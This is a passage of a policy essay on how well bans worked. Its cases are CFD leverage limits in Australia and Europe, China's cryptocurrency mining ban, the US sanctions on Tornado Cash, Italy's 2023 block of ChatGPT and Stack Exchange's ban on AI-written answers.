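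But the number of retail clients active in a typical quarter had also fallen by 79%, from about 512,000 to 110,000. The net loss per active client was therefore about $650 a quarter, not far below the earlier $730. The comparison is imperfect because many of the clients who left were foreigners and the earlier year included the turmoil of the pandemic. Even so, most of the lasting fall in losses seems to have come from having fewer clients, and some of those who left were still trading.

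### Where the customers went

The most damaging loophole let sellers reclassify retail customers as wholesale or professional clients, whom the bans did not cover. Active wholesale accounts in Australia rose from 1,357 in the second quarter of 2020 to 12,328 a year later, and ASIC found that sellers had reclassified most of the new ones from retail. In Europe, reclassified professionals were about 8% of the online broker Plus500's customers in the third quarter of 2018 but generated 38% of its revenue there, according to Finance Magnates' *Plus500 expects trading for 2018 to beat expectations despite slump in Q3* (2018). Sellers therefore had a strong reason to reclassify their most active customers.

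Wholesale clients in Australia who lost money in the year to June 2024 lost $738 million in total, an average of about $88,000 each, compared with $3,400 for retail clients who lost money. After subtracting the winners' profits, retail and wholesale clients together lost about $201 million a quarter, compared with $372 million a quarter for retail clients alone before the limits. By this measure, losses fell by a little under half, or by more if wholesale clients were already losing heavily before the limits. Some wholesale clients can no doubt afford the risk, but ASIC has begun reviewing how sellers classify clients after finding that five firms accounted for much of the reclassification from retail to wholesale.

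Sellers moved other customers' accounts abroad. In a survey of ten Australian sellers, six had transferred 45,000 to 50,000 clients, nearly all foreign, to offshore affiliates, typically in countries without similar limits. That equals about a third of the fall in active retail accounts when the limits began. LeapRate's *ESMA warns providers selling CFDs to retail clients* describes the same practice in Europe, along with foreign firms that advertised high-leverage CFDs to Europeans online.

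Firms could also get round the rules by selling near-identical products. The European limits left out warrants and turbo certificates, which resemble CFDs (Mondaq, *European Securities and Markets Authority confirms product intervention*). British regulators included "CFD-like options" in their own rules (FCA, 2019, *Restricting contract for difference products*). In October 2026, ASIC's chair compared prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events, to binary options, which Australia also bans for retail clients (Bulusu, 2026, *ASIC chair questions public interest value of event contracts*).

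Fraud by unlicensed sellers is harder to measure because their customers' losses do not appear in the data that licensed firms report. A ban could drive some customers to sellers who keep their deposits. Regulators cannot rule this out from their figures, and if it happened, the bans would look more successful than they were.

Licensed firms also broke the rules. ASIC (2026) found that more than half of Australia's CFD sellers had given illegal margin discounts to customers who held opposing bets on the same asset. A customer who bet both that gold would rise and that it would fall, for example, paid interest on both contracts but could not profit from the pair.

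Hobart (2026), in *ASIC Proposes 10-Year CFD Order Extension to 2037*, reports that ASIC wants to require full margin on every contract and cover CFDs settled in digital assets. ASIC is also asking whether the public should be able to buy certain CFDs on options. In the year to June 2024, 85% of retail clients who traded CFDs on options lost money. Chmiel (2026), in *ASIC Sets Q4 Consultation on CFD Leverage Rules Ahead of 2027 Expiry*, reports that ASIC plans to seek the minister's approval in early 2027.

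### Why the limits did comparatively well

A CFD is a contract with the firm that sells it, so ASIC could enforce its rules through the roughly 60 firms licensed to sell CFDs in Australia. It could demand their data, inspect their websites and make them correct breaches. After ASIC challenged the margin discounts, 28 firms refunded more than $36 million. Enforcement was slow, since ASIC identified the discounts only in 2024, but a regulator can rarely get refunds from an anonymous seller abroad. A ban on cryptocurrencies is harder to enforce because they can change hands without such a firm.

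A chokepoint can secure compliance with a ban, but it doesn't ensure that the ban reduces harm. Brokers and exchanges also enforced the American short-selling ban of 2008, yet there is little sign that it made banks safer. With CFDs, the harm came directly from the product. Cutting leverage from 500:1 to 30:1 makes a customer's exposure almost 17 times smaller for the same deposit, which reduces the loss from any given price move.

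Customers also had little reason to fight the limits, since as a group they were losing money. They could have restored their old exposure by depositing more, but the retail money that Australian sellers held fell from $2.71 billion in January 2021 to $2.21 billion in July. Still, the limits hurt investors who used CFDs to offset other risks, because they had to put up more cash, and may also have hurt people who enjoyed the gamble and could afford it.

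Sellers bore much of the cost. In November 2018, the London broker CMC Markets reported a 76% fall in half-year profit, which it blamed on calm markets and the European rules (McKee, Whittaker and Troullinou, 2018). Complying was cheap by comparison. Australian sellers spent $4.7 million implementing the limits, 76% less than ASIC had forecast.

### Was it the notice that made the difference?

Sellers and customers had advance warning, which might explain the results better than the chokepoint does. Australian sellers had five months after the final order to change their systems, and customers had time to close or shrink their positions. The warning doesn't seem to have caused a rush to trade, since retail clients opened CFDs worth $2.7 trillion in the last quarter before the limits, down from $4.8 trillion two quarters earlier.

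However, sellers used the same months to move customers into categories the rules didn't cover. The number of active wholesale clients in Australia tripled from 2,624 in the last quarter of 2020 to 7,938 in the first quarter of 2021, before the limits took effect. Plus500's reclassified customers brought in about a fifth of its European revenue in the quarter before the European limits began. Notice probably made the change cheaper and more orderly, but it also gave sellers time to protect their most profitable business.

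Comparing Europe with Australia can't show whether the CFD restrictions worked because of long notice or because regulators controlled the sellers, since both gave at least five months' warning from the first proposals. Britain's ban on disposable vapes also came with long notice, but it had to reach thousands of shops and cut waste only modestly, so long notice is evidently not enough by itself. Customers escaped the CFD restrictions mainly through professional status and offshore affiliates, where the regulators' control over sellers ended, which also favours control as the explanation. A better test would be a leverage cap imposed overnight on the same licensed firms.

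## Cryptocurrency bans: China's miners and the Tornado Cash software

Governments that ban cryptocurrencies have fewer chokepoints than the regulators of CFDs had. China banned trading and mining in 2021. The ban drove much of the mining abroad, and some continued secretly in China. In 2022 the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from and that nobody could switch off. Its use fell by about 70% but did not stop.

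### Miners, exchanges and smart contracts

Bitcoin keeps its record of payments, the blockchain, on thousands of computers around the world. Miners compete to add each new block of payments by using machines to guess a number that meets a set condition. The winner earns new bitcoins plus fees. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) likens this to a lottery in which processing power generates the tickets. Most people buy cryptocurrency through an exchange, a company that swaps it for ordinary money. Some blockchains, notably Ethereum, also store smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out money by fixed rules when someone uses them.

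A government can shut down an exchange much as it would shut down a stockbroker. Miners are harder to stop because they need only machines, electricity and an internet connection, and a machine earns the same amount of bitcoin wherever it runs.

### China's bans of 2017 and 2021

In September 2017 Chinese authorities ordered an immediate stop to initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling newly created cryptocurrencies (Baker McKenzie, *China's central bank declares all cryptocurrency transactions illegal*, 2021). They also told domestic exchanges to stop trading, and the largest closed their Chinese platforms within weeks.

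The central bank later said the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading had dropped from over 90% to under 1%. But most of that drop came months before the ban, when the exchanges started charging fees under pressure from the central bank. Before the fees, traders could inflate volumes by trading back and forth for free. Some exchanges also moved abroad and kept their Chinese customers, who paid one another in yuan.

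Mining stayed legal until 2021. Inner Mongolia banned it that March on environmental grounds, and in May a committee of China's cabinet signalled a national crackdown on mining and trading, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2021). Sichuan, Xinjiang and other provinces ordered miners to stop in May and June, so most miners had at most weeks to prepare. In September the central bank and nine other authorities declared all cryptocurrency business illegal, including online services that overseas exchanges offered to Chinese residents. A 2026 notice on the risks of virtual currencies has since replaced the September order, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*.

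### How much mining stopped

The best-known estimates of where mining takes place come from a research centre at the University of Cambridge. They show that China's share fell to zero after the ban, then jumped back to over a fifth within a month. The Cambridge series stops in January 2022, so the last two rows of the table come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor.

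| Period | China's share of world mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance infers location from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their machines and share the rewards. A pool can see the IP address of each miner's equipment, which usually reveals the country. Four pools sent Cambridge their members' total computing power by country. According to the centre's *Methodology*, these pools covered only 32% to 38% of world mining, and the researchers assumed that the rest was spread across countries in the same way.

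A miner can evade this method by connecting through a virtual private network or another relay in a different country. In August 2021 the map showed 4.7% of world mining in Ireland and 4.5% in Germany, though the researchers knew of little or no mining in either country.

Hidden connections probably explain much of China's sudden return as well. Miners could hardly have found or built secret sites for a fifth of the world's mining in one month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that many had never left, but first connected through foreign relays and then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. Nearby relays are more profitable because they are faster, and a miner who reports a winning guess too late may earn nothing. Underground miners hid from the local authorities by using small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the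 public grid.

Still, the ban did shut down a lot of mining. The Bitcoin network's total computing power can be worked out without knowing where the miners are, and by the start of July 2021 it had fallen 45% from its May level. de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*, point out that this is close to the 44% of mining that pools had reported in China just before the crackdown. So the reported zero may have been roughly right in early July and wrong by August, if some miners had by then restarted their machines behind foreign relays.

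China's share of bitcoin mining had also been falling before the ban, from 75.5% to 46% in 19 months. Part of this decline may not be real, because Cambridge added a mainly American pool to its sample in early 2021, as The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) noted. If the rest was real, some of the later fall would have happened without a ban.

The latest estimates, in Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), blend pool data with machine sales and the use of mining software. Because this method differs from Cambridge's, the small differences between the two sets of figures mean little. But both still place China among the world's three largest mining countries despite the ban. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some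 energy-rich provinces. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, reports that enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing underground mining.

### Where the machines went

Banning Bitcoin mining in one country encourages it elsewhere, because under Bitcoin's rules a ban raises profits for the remaining miners, including any who continue illegally at home. The software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that somebody wins about every ten minutes, however many machines are running. After 45% of the world's mining power switched off, each remaining machine could therefore expect to earn about 80% more bitcoin once the difficulty had adjusted.

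Between April and August 2021, the American share of world mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). The migration was smaller than these figures suggest, because the American share would have risen to about 31% even if China's 46% had vanished and no miners had moved.

Absolute figures are better evidence. American mining power grew from 26 quintillion guesses a second in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. Some of this growth came from new machines that American firms would have bought anyway, since their mining power was already rising quickly before the ban. The whole network's mining power had almost returned to its pre-ban level by late December 2021, and it set a record in February 2022.

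Kazakhstan's boom was brief. Repeated power cuts in late 2021 and a week without internet in January 2022 forced miners to stop work. The government raised taxes on mining and began cracking down on unregistered miners. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten mining countries.

### Did mining become dirtier?

De Vries and colleagues combined the Cambridge map with data on each country's electricity sources. They estimate that Bitcoin mining emitted 558 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in August 2021, 17% more than the 2020 average of 478. The share of miners' electricity from renewable sources fell from 41.6% to 25.1%, and the share from natural gas roughly doubled to 30.8%.

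The main reason was the loss of Chinese hydropower. Miners used to move their machines to Sichuan in the rainy season, when dams there produced more electricity than the region could use, and back to coal-burning Xinjiang in the dry season. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). Miners who left for Kazakhstan got electricity from inefficient power stations that burn hard coal.

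August falls in the rainy season, when Chinese mining had been at its cleanest, so comparing August 2021 with the whole of 2020 probably understates the change. But the map showed no mining in China that month. If a fifth of the world's miners were still there behind foreign relays, the study used the wrong carbon intensity for their electricity, and it's hard to say whether it was too high or too low. When De Vries and colleagues checked the most obvious case of false locations by removing Germany and Ireland from the map, the estimated intensity rose by a further 3%.

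The study also relies on each country's average electricity mix, which can miss the effect of a new mine. New York state gets most of its electricity from low-carbon sources, but miners there restarted disused fossil-fuel plants. The 17% is a rough estimate, though the case that mining became somewhat dirtier for a time is fairly strong.

With a 17% rise in carbon intensity, emissions from mining fall only if its electricity use falls by more than about 14%. The ban may have reduced electricity use by that much for a few weeks in the summer of 2021, but not after the network recovered.

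### Did China get what it wanted?

China's leaders cited financial stability and energy conservation as reasons for the ban. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* opens with a longer list of dangers from trading, including fraud, gambling, pyramid schemes and money laundering. Many outside observers think the government also wanted to stop people from using cryptocurrency to move money out of the country.

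China probably uses less electricity for Bitcoin mining than it did before the ban. In May 2021 mining used about 13 gigawatts worldwide, so China's 44% share would have been about 5.7. By mid-2026 China had more mining power than before the ban, at about 115 quintillion guesses a second compared with 70, but machines had become much more efficient. At the average efficiency of the firms that Cambridge surveyed in 2024, 115 quintillion guesses a second would take about 3 gigawatts, though the true figure could be higher because underground miners may use older machines. Without a ban, Chinese mining might well have grown along with the rest of the industry. So the ban seems to have saved electricity in China, but it did little or nothing to reduce Bitcoin's energy use worldwide.

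The strongest argument for China's cryptocurrency ban is that it left no big domestic exchange that could collapse with Chinese customers' money. Several large cryptocurrency firms collapsed in 2022, including the exchange FTX. But a Chinese resident who used an offshore exchange could still lose everything, with little chance of help from a Chinese court. It's also unclear how much the ban protected the wider financial system, since the 2022 crash did limited damage to mainstream banks in countries that allowed trading. The ban probably reduced the number of Chinese people exposed to losses but left those who kept trading with less protection.

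**Capital flight.** China limits how much foreign currency its residents can buy each year. Residents can get around the limit by buying bitcoin with yuan and selling it abroad for dollars. Mining has the same effect, because a miner pays for electricity in yuan and receives an asset that can be sold anywhere.

Mining now looks like a small route for capital flight for a country of China's size. The network creates about 164,000 new bitcoins a year, so a 12.2% share is about 20,000, worth roughly $1.2 billion at mid-2026 prices. Even that overstates capital flight, because miners have to sell some of their bitcoin to pay their bills. Trading could move far more, but there are no good figures because people who break currency rules hide it. The ban closed the most convenient route but left private deals between individuals, so there is no sound basis for calling it a success or a failure on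 this aim.

### Nigeria's ban on bank accounts

Nigeria could use its banks as a chokepoint, but they couldn't recognise the payments it wanted to stop. In February 2021 the central bank ordered banks to close the accounts of anyone dealing in cryptocurrency. Exchanges could no longer accept deposits in naira, the national currency, so customers turned to person-to-person trading. An online platform held the seller's cryptocurrency until the buyer's naira arrived by ordinary bank transfer, which looked to the bank like any other payment between two people.

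The ban thus stopped cryptocurrency firms from using banks, but their customers still could, and the trade became harder for the authorities to monitor. The central bank lifted the ban in December 2023. Within months, as the naira fell, the government was accusing the exchange Binance of enabling currency speculation, partly through its person-to-person market.

### Tornado Cash, a program without an operator

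Every payment on the Ethereum blockchain is public, so anyone who knows a person's Ethereum address, which works like an account number, can see all the payments made with it. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hides the link between a payment's sender and recipient.

A user deposits a fixed amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, in a pool with other people's deposits, and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. The main pools take deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether. The amounts are fixed because an unusual sum would be easy to match to its withdrawal. A pool with one depositor gives no privacy, but if 1,000 people have each deposited one ether, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing which of them is making a withdrawal.

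Such a program has lawful uses, such as hiding one's savings from strangers, but thieves can use it too. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury said that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. At least $455 million of that was stolen on behalf of North Korea, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*.

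In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers gave up the power to change its contracts, so nobody could turn them off, block a user or freeze a deposit. The maker of an open-weight AI model likewise cannot recall copies already released. The Treasury could act only on the people and companies that users relied on to reach the program.

### What fell and what continued

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers Tornado Cash from January 2020 to December 2023. It found no sign that users had expected the sanctions. The price of TORN, a token that gives its owners a vote on how Tornado Cash is run, peaked the day before the announcement and fell by about 60% over the next few days.

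| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 |

Activity stayed low until the end of the study. The program's main websites had gone offline, and some large exchanges blocked payments involving its addresses. Users could still reach the contracts directly, but this took more skill.

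Pool balances recovered more than the number of transactions did. Many users withdrew their deposits when the sanctions began, but balances then grew again. The three smaller pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool, which held most of the money, averaged about 4,300 ether less. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Tornado Cash still protected users' privacy, but less well because fewer people were using it.

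The averages make the recovery look somewhat stronger than it was, because the earlier period includes early 2020, when the program was new. The study describes its comparison of the pools as difference-in-differences, but the sanctions covered every pool, so there is no unaffected group. The slump in cryptocurrency prices in 2022 may also have reduced activity. Still, transactions dropped so sharply after the announcement that the sanctions were almost certainly the main cause.

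The 72% drop in transactions is a poor guide to how much harm the sanctions prevented, because money laundering may not have fallen as much. Law-abiding users had the most reason to leave, and the study could not separate their transactions from those of criminals. Their departure made laundering somewhat harder, since launderers hide their transactions among other people's. But launderers can also switch tools. The analytics firm Elliptic reported in 2024 that North Korean hackers had returned to Tornado Cash after American authorities seized Sinbad, another mixing service they had been using.

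### How far the intermediaries complied

A Tornado Cash transaction takes effect only when it enters a block on the Ethereum blockchain. Specialists called builders choose the transactions for each block and offer it to a proposer, which the network picks at random. The proposer usually selects the block that pays the most, and thousands of other computers then check and record it.

Brownworth and colleagues looked for cooperation with the sanctions at each of these stages. They define cooperation as refusing to handle Tornado Cash transactions, whether or not the law required it, because many participants were outside the United States. Cooperation was strongest among users and weaker at each later stage.

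The builders' response depended heavily on the courts. Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury a month after the announcement, arguing that it had no authority to sanction software. While the case was undecided, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose. A federal court sided with the Treasury on 17 August 2023, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including these transactions.

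Even this did not stop the program, because a user needs only one willing builder. Among the large builders, Titan Builder, which made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks, handled nearly all the remaining transactions. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a user who depended entirely on Titan would have waited about two minutes on average. With a builder that made 1% of blocks, the wait would have been 20 minutes. A halt of this kind only inconveniences users unless almost every intermediary takes part.

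The two largest proposers, which together handled 40% of blocks, continued to accept blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Some other proposers never accepted them, which shows that refusing was practical. Brownworth and colleagues saw no effort to reject such blocks among the computers that check and record them.

Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees on average, so the intermediaries who kept handling them don't seem to have done so for money. Brownworth and colleagues attribute their choice to a philosophical belief that the network should carry every valid transaction. Some may also have thought that the sanctions didn't apply to them, or seen no reason to set up a filter. The reaction to the court ruling suggests that legal uncertainty mattered a lot, at least to builders.

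Brownworth and colleagues think that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, because by late 2023 it depended so much on one builder, Titan. This may be too pessimistic, since anyone can become a builder and another firm could have replaced Titan if it had stopped. But the dependence on Titan suggests that a government could achieve more by clarifying the rules for builders than by adding more addresses to a sanctions list.

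### The courts and the developers

In November 2024 a federal appeals court overturned the Treasury's legal victory, ruling that the department had exceeded its powers. The law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The judges held that smart contracts that nobody can change are not property, because nobody can own them or stop others from using them. The ruling didn't cover contracts that somebody still controls, and the judges said that updating the law was a job for Congress.

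The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, after more than two and a half years. The sanctions set no conditions for allowing its use again, so they ended because of a lawsuit, not because anybody had shown that the danger had passed. Builders and exchanges that had gone to some trouble to comply learned that the order had been unlawful. They may be slower to obey the next one, though nobody seems to have measured this.

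Governments also prosecuted the people who wrote the program. Dutch police arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the sanctions began, and in May 2024 a court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He appealed. American prosecutors charged two others, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. Two years later a New York jury found Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaching sanctions. Semenov had not been arrested by then.

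Prosecuting developers may deter others from publishing similar programs, or lead them to publish anonymously. It may also discourage people who write privacy software for lawful purposes. The prosecutions could not stop the contracts already on the blockchain, which kept accepting deposits throughout both trials.

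## Bans on using AI: Italy's block of ChatGPT and Stack Exchange's rule against AI answers

A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers is much easier to halt than a program on a blockchain. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy a day after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data. The block seems to have disrupted programmers only briefly. Estimates of the harm to companies are larger but less certain, and nobody measured whether the block protected privacy. Around the same time, some question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network banned answers written by AI. Their moderators often couldn't tell who was using AI, but the number of answers that looked AI-written still fell.

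### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. The other grounds, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), were that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI meant it for users over 13.

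The order required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, so on 31 March OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that no press report had hinted at a ban. Users therefore had no chance to rush to act before it took effect. Use of ChatGPT had to pass through OpenAI's servers, and the Garante could threaten the company with a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

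OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions and promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use and correct or delete false information about them, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline.

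Italy's halt therefore had a clear restart condition, unlike the American sanctions on Tornado Cash, though the Garante did not set it until 12 days after the order. The condition was fairly easy to meet, since the age check relied on the age the user typed in. The two remaining requirements were a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign on television, radio, newspapers and the internet. Both were due after the service returned, when OpenAI had less reason to hurry, and the Garante later accused it of not running the campaign as ordered.

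### The fine that a court annulled

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had not identified a legal basis before training its models and had not reported the March 2023 leak to the authority. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

The court ruled that the Garante was the wrong authority to impose the fine. Under European data protection law, a company with a base in the EU normally answers to the authority of that country. OpenAI had no such base when ChatGPT launched, but Ireland's authority recognised its Irish subsidiary as one in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The court held that any case without a final decision had to move to Ireland, and did not examine OpenAI's other objections.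 No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law in the ways the Garante alleged.

Another block like the one in 2023 is still possible after the ruling. The court noted that European law lets a national authority take temporary measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. An authority may therefore be able to halt an AI service in a day and then lack the power to punish the company behind it. The episode was embarrassing for the Garante, which had removed the decision from its website by the time the court annulled it, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

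### What programmers did without it

The best-known estimate of the block's effect, from Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), is that Italian programmers' output halved for two days. The paper uses public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian users with users in Austria and France by difference-in-differences.

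The halving applies to one narrow measure, the chance that a user published a finished version of some software on a given day. It is normally about 2.4%, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation. Three broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, and none of the measures clearly changed among users who listed no organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no effect from the third working day onward. They suggested that programmers had spent the first two days finding ways round the block.

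A year later they replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and the main result changed.

| | First version, 2023 | Second version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Working days after the block | First two, then the next three | First four |
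| Main measure | Publishing finished software | Any productive activity that day |
| Overall result | Down about 50% for two days among users with an organisation | No clear change |
| Less experienced users | Not studied separately in this way | Up about 8% |

In the second version, less experienced users did more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Experienced users closed somewhat fewer issues (reported bugs and tasks). Kreitmeir and Raschky think that beginners had been losing time to errors in ChatGPT's code that they couldn't recognise, though ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

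The gain for beginners is less certain than the table suggests. The rise in accepted changes remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, but the rise in activity did not. "Less experienced" also means only that someone opened their GitHub account in 2017 or later, so the group may include veteran programmers. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study, estimates that the block immediately reduced Italian users' productivity by 8.7%. The average effect could therefore have been a small loss or nothing, but a lasting collapse is unlikely.

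Programmers could also still lawfully use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, throughout. The studies therefore measure the effect of losing one chatbot, which is a much smaller loss than losing all AI help.

### How many people got round the block

OpenAI identified Italian users by their internet addresses, so they could regain access through a virtual private network (VPN) or Tor, a free network that hides where its users are. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on the first working day of the block, it raised Italian searches about VPNs by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Over the week, about 10% more Italians than expected used Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to detect, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed.

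The surge in searches faded within days, but evasion may have continued, since someone with a working VPN doesn't need to search for another. *Beyond Code* also found that searches returned to normal after the block ended. None of these figures measures how many people kept using ChatGPT. Evasion was probably more common at home than at work, because many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks.

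### Exposed companies and their investors

Bertomeu and colleagues studied the block's effect on share prices. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe, and classed those in information and professional services as exposed, because ChatGPT could help with many of their tasks. During the block, shares in exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than expected from the comparison. Shares in small and young companies also did worse than those in large and old ones, perhaps because ChatGPT had been helping small and young companies compete.

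Much of that 9% comes from gains outside Italy. Exposed companies in the rest of Europe beat less exposed ones by 4.7% over the same weeks, so exposed Italian companies trailed other Italian companies by only about 4%. The 9% estimate is right only if exposed Italian companies would have made similar gains without the block.

The lack of a clear recovery in the shares also casts doubt on whether the block caused their fall. Four weeks without a chatbot can hardly destroy 9% of a company's value, so investors must have feared longer restrictions if the block was the cause. If so, the shares should have recovered at least partly when ChatGPT returned, but they did not noticeably do so over the next two months. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors still feared regulation. But something else may have depressed these shares, especially as the block had no detectable effect on the Italian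 market as a whole.

The evidence on financial analysts is stronger because it compares people who were following the same company at the same time. Once the block began, the chance that an analyst based in Italy would publish any earnings forecast for a given Italian company in a given month fell by about 11 percentage points relative to foreign analysts. The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), also used software to detect AI-written text in analysts' reports. Signs of AI use fell among the Italian analysts, and forecasting fell most among those whose earlier reports had looked AI-assisted. The block evidently reduced AI use in at least one profession, even though people could use VPNs to get around it.

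Forecasts also became less accurate, and bid-ask spreads on Italian shares widened, as they had under the short-selling bans. Investors may have found it harder to make sense of company news without ChatGPT. But the spread comparison is between countries, so other Italian news that month could have contributed to the widening.

### Did the block protect anyone's privacy?

Neither group of researchers measured the harm that the Garante was trying to prevent. The block could do little about the Garante's main complaint, the use of personal data for training, because OpenAI had already trained its models on that data. The block did keep many Italians from typing new personal details into ChatGPT for four weeks, which would have protected them if the service had leaked again.

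The conditions for ChatGPT's return probably did more for privacy than the block itself. The value of those conditions depends on how many people used the new tools to object or have their data deleted, and no public count seems to exist. The benefits also spread beyond Italy, because OpenAI promised more rights to users across Europe when it reopened the service. France, Spain and Germany had only announced investigations that April. Their residents got some of the benefit without losing access, which makes them a poor comparison group for measuring the effect on privacy.

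*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reported Bertomeu's complaint that the Garante had acted without consulting anyone or weighing the costs. Consulting first leaves people exposed for longer. But the usual argument for a surprise ban was weak here, because a rush to use ChatGPT before the block would have done little harm. A week's notice would have let companies prepare, and might have been enough to get OpenAI to negotiate.

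All these results date from when ChatGPT was four months old and many people were still trying it out. A similar block would probably be more disruptive now that far more people depend on AI at work, though they also have more substitutes. When Claude Fable 5 went offline for 19 days in June 2026, most of the 297 developers tracked in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) switched to another model and completed about as much work as before. They could not have switched if the halt had covered every chatbot.

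### DeepSeek in 2025

The Garante issued a similar order on 30 January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free chatbot had become popular worldwide within days. OpenAI had offered to cooperate, but DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

South Korea's privacy regulator got more cooperation from DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there in mid-February on the regulator's advice and resumed them in late April after changing its privacy policy. But the website stayed open, and people who already had the app could keep using it and giving DeepSeek their data, so the suspension mainly stopped new users from joining.

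Because DeepSeek's main models were open-weight, neither authority could stop people from running their own copies. But someone who runs a copy at home sends DeepSeek no data, so switching from the app to a local copy removes the privacy harm that worried the regulators. If they had instead feared what the model could help people do, a halt on the app would have achieved very little.

### Stack Exchange bans AI answers

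Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer sites, each on its own subject and run largely by volunteers. By April 2023, 18 of them had banned AI-written answers, mostly because moderators worried that the answers were unreliable. The sites could not block access to ChatGPT, so moderators had to identify its writing using their own judgement and detection software. They deleted suspect answers and sometimes suspended the people who had posted them.

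*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 Stack Exchange sites that banned AI answers with 85 similar sites without a ban. It matched the sites on features such as age, activity and subject, then applied difference-in-differences to weekly data from ChatGPT's release to early April 2023.

| Effect of the ban | All sites | Science and technology | Other subjects |
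|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | +13% | No clear change | +22% |
| Answers per question | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Questions with an accepted answer within eight hours | −3.3 points | No clear change | −6.7 points |

An accepted answer is one the asker has marked as solving the problem. Only about 17% of questions normally got one within eight hours, so a fall of 3.3 percentage points means that roughly a fifth fewer questions were solved that quickly.

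Stack Exchange's ban probably attracted questions by assuring people that a human would answer. Questions increased in subjects where AI was unreliable and where people valued contact with others. Quick solutions became rarer mainly where AI gave good answers and personal contact mattered less, as one would expect if some contributors had been using AI to save time. People also wrote longer and more personal questions and answers after the ban.

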